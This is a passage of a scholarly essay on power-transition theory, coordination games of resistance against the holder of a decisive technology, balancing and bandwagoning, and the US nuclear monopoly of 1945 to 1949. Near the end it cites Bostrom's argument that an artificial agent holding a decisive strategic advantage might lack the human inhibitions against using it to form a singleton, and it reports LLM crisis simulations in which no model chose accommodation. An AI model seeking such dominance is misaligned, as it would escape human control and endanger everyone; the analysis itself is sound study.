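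Timing should also help, since a preventive war makes most sense before the challenger overtakes the dominant state, while a challenger does better to wait until afterwards. But power-transition theorists have not settled on when to expect war. Organski originally expected the challenger to attack before it caught up, although he called such an attack foolish. He and Kugler then found that the challenger attacked after overtaking. By 2000, as Levy notes in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, their successors were reporting that the probability of war rose before the overtaking and fell after it.

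The preventive account also has trouble explaining why declining states so often do nothing. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) gave the motive a measurable definition and estimated its effect on the probability of war. The motive was often present when states fought, but it had no consistent statistical effect. Fear of decline is evidently not enough by itself to cause war.

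Organski and Kugler found that the losers of major wars recovered in less than two decades to roughly where they would have been without the war. If that holds generally, a preventive war against a growing economy only delays the transition. The holder of a decisive technology could gain more by banning the loser from developing the technology, but it would have to enforce the ban long after the war ended.

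### A jump instead of a climb

A new technology can change relative strength far faster than economic growth can. Suppose it triples its owner's effective strength until the other side has a working equivalent. The table shows the challenger's strength as a percentage of the dominant power's.

| Before the technology | First holder | During exclusivity | After the other side catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
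| 90% | Dominant power | 30% | 90% |
| 30% | Challenger | 90% | 30% |
| 50% | Challenger | 150% | 50% |

In the first case, where the dominant power gains the technology, Organski's theory predicts peace as long as that power is the sole holder, because a challenger at 30% is too weak to fight. Gilpin and Copeland would expect the holder to be tempted to attack in those same years, because it can foresee that the challenger will return to 90% once it has a working copy. This case would test the two accounts more clearly than the world wars, where both predict much the same fighting.

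The second case creates parity overnight. The dominant power may have made no preparations, and neither side has had a long period in which to adjust borders, trade or status. In the third case the challenger passes through the zone of parity almost instantly. Organski's original version, in which the challenger attacks before overtaking, then implies that the danger has already passed, while the version he published with Kugler implies that it has just begun. In a slow transition the two versions differ by only a few years on the timing of war, but here they differ on whether the theory predicts war at all.

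Neither version accounts for a challenger whose lead is temporary. Organski's challengers expect to keep growing, so they can be patient. A challenger that leads because of a technology will fall back to 30% or 50% once the dominant power copies that technology. It therefore has both of the motives that the rival theories treat separately, dissatisfaction with the existing order and fear of its own decline.

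The holder may also become dissatisfied even if it was already dominant. Organski assumed that the dominant power was satisfied because it had designed the order to serve its interests. But if its strength triples and its share of the benefits stays the same, it begins to resemble one of his newcomers, whose power exceeds their share of the benefits. Chan observes that the theory leaves open whether a dominant power becomes readier to fight when it grows stronger still, and he points to the American wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya after the Soviet collapse. Those wars are weak evidence, since the war in Afghanistan, for example, followed an attack on American soil, but the question is still relevant to a holder.

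The table replaces gross national product, Organski and Kugler's measure of power, with "effective strength". This is a significant change because a weapon can transform a war without adding much to national output. Organski and Kugler concluded that even nuclear weapons had not changed the structure of power on which international politics rests, so they did not regard this as a defect in their measure. On that view, sole possession of the bomb should have made little difference to the danger of a transition. Anyone who disagrees has to estimate effective strength by something other than national output.

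History offers few sudden jumps, so simulation is an obvious alternative. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. One state had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Payne wanted to see, among other things, whether play would match power-transition theory's predictions about rising and declining powers. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, which superficially resembles the behaviour of a state about to lose its opportunity.

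This is weak evidence about states. The models' training text almost certainly included these theories, so when their play fits a theory, they may be imitating it. The games also involved no real population to lose, army that might disobey or parliament to persuade. Payne says such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

### Leading industries or widespread use

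A technology can also change the ranking of states by making one of them richer. George Modelski and William Thompson, in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), argued that each leading power since the fifteenth century rose by pioneering new industries or trades. Portugal did so with the spice trade, Britain later with cotton and railways, and the United States with steel, electrical goods and cars. In their account, a country that dominates a fast-growing new sector earns monopoly profits, which help pay for the navy and other forces that world leadership requires. The early period of exclusivity matters most, because the country's lead shrinks as others imitate it, until a new group of industries gives some country the next opportunity.

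Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), replied that the larger gains come later, when a technology spreads through the whole economy. He studied general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which many industries can use but which take decades to raise productivity because firms have to reorganise their work around them. The country that adopts them most widely benefits most, even if it didn't invent them. Ding thought wide adoption depended more on a broad supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories.

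Ding studies the three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, especially synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the economic leader. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and for a time in memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding explains by the wider use of computers across the American economy.

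If Ding is right, sole control of a new industry is a poor route to lasting economic leadership, and a holder that keeps its technology in a few firms may lose to a rival that learns to use it throughout its economy. The transition would again be slow enough for Organski's theory to apply. But three cases are few, and each, like the four wars, has more than one possible explanation. Ding's argument is also about productivity across an economy, so it is less reassuring about a weapon, which a single government programme can build and use without waiting for the rest of the country to adopt it.

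## When do others submit to the holder, and when do they resist together?

Power-transition theory mostly compares two leading states, but the holder of a decisive technology usually faces many actors at once. The holder may be able to defeat any one of them and still lose to enough of them acting together. Each has to guess what the others will do, so the holder's power depends partly on those guesses.

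A coordination game shows how this works. Suppose there are many others, none of them large enough to affect the outcome alone, and each must either resist or submit. They stop the holder if at least a share *k* of them resist. Each resister gains *b* if they succeed and loses *c* if they fail, while submitting gives 0. An actor that puts the chance of success at *p* expects *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* from resisting, so it resists if

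*p* ≥ *c*/(*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, an actor needs to be at least 75% confident of success. If the loss from failure, *c*, is 9 instead, the actor needs to be at least 90% confident.

When *k* is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows its value, two outcomes are stable. If every actor expects the others to resist, they all resist and each gains *b*. If every actor expects the others to submit, they all submit, because a lone resister would lose *c*. The holder has the same weapons in both cases. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (2007), Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan use a game of this kind to study bank runs, currency attacks and revolutions against dictators.

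The game assumes that only the resisters share the gain from stopping the holder, perhaps as spoils or as the goodwill of the other victors. If everyone benefits equally, a small actor does best to submit and hope that the others succeed. Resistance then requires either a reward for taking part or a few actors so large that their own choices decide the result.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a time or place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, the one of several workable options that stands out enough for each person to expect the others to choose it. Myerson (2019) argues that a ruler's power comes from the same effect, because subjects obey the person they expect other subjects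 to obey. The sole holder of a technology stands out in this way because there is only one holder to join, while a coalition against it might form around any of several leaders.

### When estimates of the holder's strength differ

Morris and Shin (2000) show in *Global Games* that a little uncertainty can leave only one possible outcome. Suppose each actor has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of *k*. An actor that thinks *k* is below 0 expects the holder to collapse anyway, so it resists regardless of what the others do. An actor that thinks *k* is above 1 submits, because resistance would fail even if everyone joined.

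These extreme cases affect everyone else. An actor whose estimate is just above 0 knows that some of the others probably have estimates below 0 and will resist regardless. Very few resisters are needed for success, so this actor resists too. An actor with a slightly higher estimate can count on all of them to resist, so it also resists, and so on upwards. Submission spreads downwards from 1 in the same way. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single value of *k*, below which actors resist and above which they submit.

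An actor whose estimate is exactly at that value can't tell whether most of the others have higher or lower estimates. In the simple case, it treats every share of resisters from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that at least a share *k* will resist is then 1 − *k*, and the actor resists if this is at least *c*/(*b* + *c*). Rearranging gives the condition

*k* ≤ *b*/(*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, the chance of success is 80%. If *c* = 3, resisting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the actors resist. They submit once *c* exceeds 4. If *c* = 9, for example, resisting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so they all submit, even though a fifth of them could stop the holder and all of them would gain by resisting together.

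This result holds only if private estimates are accurate enough relative to public information. In the version that Angeletos and colleagues use, if public information leaves *k* uncertain with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, private estimates with a standard deviation of up to 10 points guarantee a single outcome. If better public information reduces the 20 points to 10, private estimates need a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* reports a further objection, that people's interactions produce public information, such as market prices, which they can use to coordinate. Sanctions, votes and troop movements could provide such information to states.

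Rivals may fail to coordinate even when they can talk to each other. Morris and Shin consider two investors who can share their private estimates before deciding whether to take a risk. They can reach the best joint outcome by speaking honestly, unless each gains from the other's investment even without investing itself. Then each has a reason to encourage the other whatever its own estimate. A holder's rivals are often in this position, since each would like the others to do the fighting.

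### How a decisive technology changes the result

A decisive technology can raise the share of resisters needed for success, make failure worse for the resisters, or make the holder the side that everyone expects the others to join. In the table, *b* is always 1. The last row assumes a 10% chance that all the others will side with the holder because it is the obvious choice. Otherwise, every share of resisters is equally likely.

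| Change | *k* | *c* | Confidence needed | Chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 3 | 75% | 80% | Resist |
| More resisters needed | 0.3 | 3 | 75% | 70% | Submit |
| Failure costs more | 0.2 | 5 | 83% | 80% | Submit |
| Holder is the obvious side | 0.2 | 3 | 75% | 72% | Submit |

A weapon that can defeat larger armies raises *k*, while one that can only punish raises *c*. Raising *c* may be enough to make others submit, even if the holder could not defeat their combined forces. A technology that lets the holder identify resisters and harm them individually would also raise *c*.

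A holder's extra strength may protect it without being used. In Morris and Shin's model of currency crises, a central bank with larger reserves faces fewer attacks because each speculator expects fewer others to attack. When the speculators' information is very accurate, this is the only way the extra reserves help. A stockpile of weapons could protect a holder in the same way, even if it were too small to defeat a united opposition.

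The holder can also change what others get by submitting. In the first row of the table, resisting is worth 0.2, so the holder can get each actor to submit by giving it slightly more than that. Mistreating those who submit gives the others more reason to resist. With *k* = 0.2 and *c* = 9, resisting is worth −1, so the others resist if they expect to lose more than 1 by submitting.

### Agreeing on a limit

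Resisters also have to agree on what would justify resistance. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. In its model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, so he falls only if both challenge him, and a group that challenges him alone ends up worse off for trying. He can therefore take from one group and share what he takes with the other, which then has little reason to risk a challenge.

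Such asymmetries make it hard for the groups to coordinate by themselves, and they may sincerely disagree about which acts are abuses. A constitution or another shared limit can help each group know when to expect the other to act. If both groups will resist any breach, even one that harms only one of them, the ruler does best to respect the limit, and nobody outside the arrangement has to enforce it.

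Weingast's example is the English revolution of 1688. The Crown had moved against one of the two main parties, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. James II then alienated the Tories too, and the two parties united against him. The settlement that followed listed acts the Crown must not commit, which made it easier for the parties to recognise a future breach together.

The most useful limit for a holder's rivals is one that everyone can see the holder cross. Rivals can usually agree on whether an army has crossed a border, but they may argue for years about whether the holder has too much influence over its neighbours' economies. The limit also has to cover attacks on unpopular rivals, because otherwise the holder can start with one of them.

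A limit on a ruler's power may strengthen him. In Myerson's model, a leader can recruit more supporters if they form a court that can bring him down, because they then have more reason to trust his promises. If a holder's own officials could act together in this way, they could also remove the holder in a coup.

### Balancing or bandwagoning

In international politics, *balancing* means joining others against the strongest or most threatening state, and *bandwagoning* means joining that state. Stephen Walt's *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) gives two reasons to expect balancing. A state that allies with the dominant power has to trust that power's continued goodwill, so it is safer to join states that can't easily dominate their allies. A new member also has more influence on the weaker side, which needs its help more.

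Two years later, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt tested this argument on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. States allied against a threatening state more often than they allied with it. He concluded that they were responding to threats rather than to power alone. In his account, a state is more threatening if it is stronger, closer, better equipped for attack or apparently more aggressive. This fits the effect of mistreatment in the game, since two equally powerful holders may face very different resistance if others expect mistreatment from only one.

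Walt's exceptions also fit the game. According to Wikisum's book summary, *Walt*, states may bandwagon when no allies are available or when a war is already under way. A state without allies has little reason to expect enough others to resist. Once a war has begun, states may be able to tell from its course which side others are likely to join. Both conditions could apply to the rivals of a holder that wins its first confrontation quickly.

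States may join the stronger side for profit as well as out of fear. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, contrasts a world where most states balance against the stronger side with one where most bandwagon, or join it. In the first, local disturbances tend to stay local, and prudent powers can limit their commitments to the places that matter most to them. In the second, small disturbances spread through the whole system. In the game, each new ally of the holder makes resistance look less promising to the next potential ally.

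Walt's Middle Eastern states chose partners in a region where none of them dominated and two rival superpowers offered support. They could resist a neighbour without standing alone, so his findings may not apply to a world with a single holder. European history also shows less balancing than the theory suggests. In an exchange of letters with the historian Paul Schroeder (Elman and Schroeder 1995), Elman was critical of Schroeder but thought he had shown that states in aggregate do not balance and that balances do not generally form.

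### A test outside modern Europe

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, looked for balancing outside Europe. Scholars had developed the theory largely from modern European history, so more European cases couldn't show that it applied elsewhere, though they could count against it.

The project's companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), contains eight case studies. They cover the ancient Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (in two chapters), ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

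The researchers tested two predictions. The first was that states should respond to a potential *hegemon*, a state able to control the foreign policy of others, mainly by balancing. The second was that, as a result, systems with two or more great powers should be normal. A state could balance by forming an alliance, building up its own strength or adopting the leading state's methods, but these counted as balancing only if their purpose was to check the potential hegemon. A state that allied with the potential hegemon against a local enemy was bandwagoning, even if it feared that enemy more.

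The second prediction failed in case after case, as one state came to dominate. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also asked whether states had tried to balance but been too weak. In their explanation, states hoped others would take on the burden, were unsure which power was most dangerous, and cared more about local quarrels. Opposing an old hegemon could also help a new one rise.

Potential hegemons exploited these divisions. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China, stresses that an expanding state could reward some opponents for standing aside while it attacked others. It could also bribe officials or set factions against each other within a single state. By 221 BCE Qin had conquered all its major rivals in this way, although together they had once been stronger than Qin. Rivals also found it hard to copy the leader's methods, because reforms that strengthen a state usually harm powerful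 people inside it.

The results depend partly on where the researchers drew the boundaries of each system. They counted a system as hierarchical if one state dominated most of it, so Rome qualified even though it still faced the Parthian Empire. A wider boundary would make some of these cases look more balanced. The ancient empires also grew over generations, and they needed officials and roads to turn conquests into lasting power. A new weapon could remove the military obstacles much faster without providing the administration needed to govern conquered territory.

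Even so, the findings make it unsafe to assume that a holder will face a coalition. A review essay summarised in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* concludes that strong versions of balance-of-power theory are inconsistent with the accumulated evidence. A weaker version may hold if it separates the pressure to balance from the claim that balances result. After the Cold War, for example, the French foreign minister said in 1999 that his country wanted a world with several centres of power, but Kaufman and colleagues found that even in 2007 there was no consensus among the great powers for a military alliance against the United States. These powers may have doubted that others would join them, or not felt threatened enough to want an alliance.

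### Who benefits from common knowledge?

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The holder benefits if it becomes common knowledge that even a united opposition would fail (*k* above 1), because no one can then hope that a larger coalition would succeed. A public demonstration can therefore help the holder more than private briefings with the same information.

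If a large enough coalition could succeed, making the exact value of *k* common knowledge may help either side. With *k* = 0.2 and *c* = 9, slightly different private estimates of *k* lead everyone to submit. Common knowledge then helps the resisters because joint resistance can again sustain itself. With *c* = 3, private estimates lead everyone to resist, and common knowledge helps the holder by making general submission possible again. In both cases, a focal point may then decide whether the others submit or resist.

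Public news can also have an effect out of proportion to its content because, as Morris and Shin explain, people learn from it what others are likely to believe as well as something about the facts. Suppose that *b* = 1, *c* = 3 and the true *k* is 0.2. Private estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and public information has one of 20 points. If the public information points to a *k* of 0.2, the equations in Angeletos and colleagues imply that about 80% of the actors resist and stop the holder. If it points to 0.4, only about 4% resist and the holder prevails, even though the change raises the average actor's estimate of *k* by only about one point. A holder can therefore gain a great deal from a display that hardly anyone finds convincing, if each rival expects the others to react to it.

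In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, a failed challenge also makes it public knowledge that the holder is stronger than some minimum, which makes another attempt less attractive. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody tries again, though new private information can make another attempt possible. If the holder's strength declines far enough, an attack can become inevitable. Rivals that expect the technology to spread therefore have a reason not to challenge the holder too early, since a failure would discourage later attempts.

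Common knowledge of the holder's conduct helps resisters more consistently. If the holder makes threats and offers in private, each rival may suspect that the others have already accepted. Publishing the terms can reveal that the holder has promised the same territory to two rivals or plans to deal with them one after the other, though it won't by itself make the rivals trust each other.

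## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. It dropped two on Japan in August 1945, when Japan was already losing the war and had no atomic bombs to retaliate with, and used none in war after that. The Soviet Union was the rival most likely to end the monopoly, but the United States neither attacked it nor threatened war to make it give up its atomic programme, although some officers, scientists and politicians wanted it to do one or the other.

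### A small arsenal

For most of this period the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official totals. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for the same years but a similar rate of growth.

| Year | Official total | Official explosive power (megatons) | Gartner's total |
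|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

The gap may exist partly because the weapons were counted at different times of year. The historian David Rosenberg gives July totals of 9, 13 and 50 for 1946, 1947 and 1948 in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), and the higher series may use year-end totals.

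These bombs were also kept as unassembled parts, in the custody of a civilian commission. According to Rosenberg, 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. Each weighed about 10,000 pounds, and crews had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over it and hoist it into the bomb bay. In 1947 only about 22 of the air force's B-29s could carry the bomb, and they needed bases much closer to the Soviet Union than any in the United States. General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in October 1948 and soon sent it on a mock attack against Dayton, Ohio. By his account, no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

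Few Americans knew any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the atomic energy law's main author, complained that only a handful of officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Stalin may have had a better idea of the number than most senators, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed figures for American uranium and plutonium production to Soviet intelligence.

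The war plans reflected these limits. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a series of plans that all opened with an atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. The planners still expected Soviet armies to overrun much of western Europe. The first plan, Pincher, relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India, and provided for an eventual invasion of the Soviet Union in case one was still necessary after the bombing.

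In May 1949 a committee of six officers, two from each service, assessed a plan for the opening offensive, which would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), estimated that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. They might also kill 2.7 million of the 28 million people living in the target cities and injure another 4 million.

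Harmon and colleagues did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought the bombing would make most of its people more willing to fight, and would not seriously impair the army's ability to advance quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. They expected shortages, especially of fuel, to weaken the army later. They still considered the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly, and favoured using it early if war came.

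The estimate is generous in one respect, because the committee was told to assume that every bomb would reach its target, which the Dayton exercise had made doubtful. By American figures, then, the bomb was not yet a decisive technology against the Soviet Union, since it could greatly improve the chances of winning a long war but could not prevent one.

### Three years or twenty?

American officials disagreed about how long they would have sole control. In June 1945, scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, sent the government *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. They argued that the basic physics was common knowledge and that Soviet scientists had understood its implications by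 1940. They also argued that the United States could not monopolise the world's uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, also expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, told a government committee that it would need about twenty. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry and thought the western powers had secured nearly all the good uranium ore.

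Franck and colleagues also estimated that the United States would need five or six years to build a substantial stockpile. Together, their figures implied that the country would lose its monopoly before it had enough bombs to exploit it. They therefore advised against using the bomb on Japan even if an arms race was unavoidable, because other countries would enter the race later and less willingly if they did not know whether the weapon worked.

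As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one the following month. An American weather aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September, and President Truman announced the news three weeks later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes the monopoly as ending far sooner than Washington had thought possible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* quotes Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington, who thought the Soviets had shown more technical capacity than even the most pessimistic American experts had expected. Yet the Chicago scientists had given the government a forecast in 1945 that proved right almost to the month, and for the most part the government planned on a less accurate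 one.

Espionage shortened the monopoly, but probably not by much. Fuchs and another physicist at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that this saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and a congressional committee in 1951 estimated 18 months or more. Stolen drawings could spare Soviet designers false starts, but the programme also had to find and refine its uranium, which was slow even with good information. Without spies, the monopoly would probably have lasted until 1950 or 1951.

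### The case for war or an ultimatum

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the United States should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and should be ready to fight if it refused. He thought Stalin would probably give way. He later denied having called for such a threat, then admitted it. John von Neumann, the mathematician who co-founded game theory, was blunter. According to an obituary in *Life* magazine, he said that if others proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

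According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Russell, Winston Churchill and others reasoned that Stalin's Soviet Union was another Hitler's Germany, and that the time to fight such a state was before it grew strong. Their argument was weakest in its comparison of Stalin to Hitler. The American diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin was much less inclined to gamble, and if he was right, waiting was far less dangerous than it had been in the 1930s.

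In the American armed forces, the argument for striking first often relied on a new definition of aggression. General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College from 1947, held that building a force meant to eventually destroy another country is an act of war, so that country can destroy the force first in self-defence. The same rule would have entitled the Soviet Union to bomb American airfields.

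The board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini shared the general's view. In December 1947 it recommended that the United States be prepared to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. Gentile recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded the report to Truman with those passages in brackets, because they regarded such a change as a political decision. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal attached a letter about legislation that would redefine aggression and oblige the president to order atomic "retaliation" to forestall an attack. Truman, who later wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace, never adopted the idea.

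Gentile reads the war plans as evidence that preventive war fitted comfortably with military thinking. That seems a fair description of the officers' theory of air power, but the plan that Harmon's committee studied called for opening a war with atomic bombs only if Soviet aggression had forced that war on the United States.

The loudest advocates of preventive war spoke after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Anderson then recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

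Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) offers an explanation for this timing. Trachtenberg found that preventive-war thinking was common among officers, officials, senators and journalists. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work highlights his claim that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars had believed. In his account, the government felt too weak to risk a major war in 1950 and 1951. Rearmament then gave it a large but temporary lead, and it was more willing to take risks until about 1954. The official stockpile figures are consistent with this, as the United States had 1,169 weapons in 1953, when the Soviet Union had perhaps a hundred. American nuclear superiority was much more usable four years after the monopoly ended than at any time during it.

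*NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy paper that reached Truman in April 1950, gave the government's reasons for rejecting preventive war. According to the paper, an atomic blow would not make the Soviet leaders capitulate, and they could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would ruin the western European societies it was supposed to protect. Many Americans, and even more people abroad, would find a surprise attack repugnant, so the victor would have trouble building a stable order afterwards. The paper allowed one exception, a counter-attack against a blow that was already on its way or imminent.

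*NSC 68* also ruled out atomic threats, listing among the "present realities" that the United States was not prepared to use its superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. It called for a much larger military build-up instead. Truman approved the build-up only after the Korean War had begun, as described in the chapter *NSC-68* of *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, who oversaw the drafting of the report.

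### The offer to give up the bomb

The United States also tried to end its monopoly by agreement. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, published a plan by David Lilienthal and a panel of advisers, of whom Oppenheimer was the most influential. Lilienthal and his advisers concluded that inspection alone could not work. The same mines and reactors serve peaceful and military purposes, so an inspector would have to judge what a government intended to do with its uranium.

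The Acheson–Lilienthal plan avoided this problem by giving an international authority ownership of all the dangerous activities, from mining onwards. Any national uranium mine or large reactor would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, others could do the same, and no bomb would be ready for some time.

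Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch first added punishments for violators and insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

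The dispute over sequence was a commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. If the United States had then delayed the last stage, the Soviet Union would have had no remedy. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

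*NSC 68* gives the American explanation of the Soviet refusal. Inspection on the necessary scale required opening up the Soviet Union, which was incompatible with its political system. The Soviet Union also regarded any country outside its control as potentially under American domination, so no international authority could seem neutral to it. The UN's membership in 1946 gave that suspicion some basis. The National Security Council conceded that the United States would lose far more weapons and production capacity, while the Soviet Union would lose far more secrecy.

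A fairer sequence might not have been enough. Holloway thinks that Stalin had decided to get his own bomb and that no plausible American offer would have changed his mind. The problem also became harder over time, because a country that has already produced bomb material can hide some of it. *NSC 68* points out that the amount the Soviet Union could hide would grow with its stockpile.

### Why the holder held back

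*Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain American choices about nuclear weapons. There are four main candidate explanations for the choices made during the monopoly years, and each fits some of the evidence.

The shortage of bombs explains much of the United States' restraint before 1948. No sensible government would have started a war against the Soviet Union with thirteen unassembled weapons and about two dozen aircraft to carry them. But the shortage was partly a result of policy. The United States built only four bombs in 1947 and 43 in 1948, and a government that meant to exploit its monopoly would have treated production as more urgent from the beginning. There was also a military reason to wait. The arsenal nearly quadrupled between 1947 and 1948 and more than tripled in the following year, so a government that expected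 its monopoly to last into the 1950s had good reason to postpone a decision.

Soviet troops in central Europe gave Moscow a way to retaliate without atomic weapons. American bombers could destroy Soviet cities, but they could not stop those troops from taking Paris. In the bargaining model, the Soviet army raised the share of the prize that a war would destroy, because western Europe was a large part of what the United States wanted to keep. This explanation is convincing for the whole period, and the Harmon report and *NSC 68* support it directly.

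Domestic politics made it hard for the United States to start or finish a war with the Soviet Union. Voters insisted on bringing the army home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in mid-1947. Truman also held down military budgets until the Korean War. Occupying a defeated Soviet Union would have required the kind of army that the country had just demobilized.

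Moral restraint is harder to measure. *Historical Trends on Preemption* considers American aversion to starting wars probably the most important reason. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald finds that a different norm, against using nuclear weapons at all, grew gradually after 1945 and was only beginning to constrain American leaders by the Korean War. Truman seems to have felt both. After Nagasaki he forbade further atomic bombing without his express order and told his cabinet that he disliked the thought of killing another 100,000 people. In 1948 he told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women and children. Yet he also let the armed forces plan to use it, and told Forrestal that he would use it if he had to. His reluctance mattered most as a restraint on starting a war, and probably would not have stopped him from using the bomb if the Soviets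 had invaded western Europe.

Bostrom discusses the monopoly in *Superintelligence* because it looks like a missed chance to form a singleton. He notes that people at the time proposed both Russell's violent route and the peaceful Baruch Plan. Besides cost, conscience and distrust among the holder's own members, he gives two reasons why a human group may leave a decisive strategic advantage unused. It may prefer a secure share of the world to a gamble on all of it, and it may be unsure whether its advantage is decisive.

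Most of these reasons fit 1945 to 1949 quite well. The United States was already the world's richest country and had a lot to lose. Its officials argued about moral limits and doubted that the bomb could win a war. Internal distrust is the least convincing reason, since American leaders do not seem to have feared that victory over the Soviet Union would let one faction seize power at home. Bostrom argues more broadly that an artificial agent might lack these inhibitions. But the Harmon report suggests that even a holder without them would have had reason to hesitate in 1949. The United States probably did not have a decisive strategic advantage, so the case is a poor test of how people behave with one.

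*Preponderance Lost*, another chapter of Nitze's biography, reports a 1966 speech in which he argued that the monopoly had been stable because the Soviet Union was on the political offensive and the United States was not. The argument was convenient for him, since he was defending continued American superiority at the time, but it is still plausible. It implies that we can learn little from the monopoly years about what an expansionist holder would do.

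### Did the monopoly give leverage?

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb's existence would be enough to win concessions from Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, when they met in London in September 1945. Molotov joked about Byrnes having an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded very little. Holloway suggests that Soviet leaders deliberately took a hard line in these years to show that atomic pressure would not work on them. If so, the monopoly may have made them more stubborn.

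The most serious test came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain, but none of them had the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air for almost a year, until the Soviet Union reopened the routes on 12 May 1949. The monopoly had not prevented the blockade. It may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport aircraft, but he had other reasons to avoid a war three years after the last one. Truman was also cautious and did not send an armed convoy to Berlin by road.

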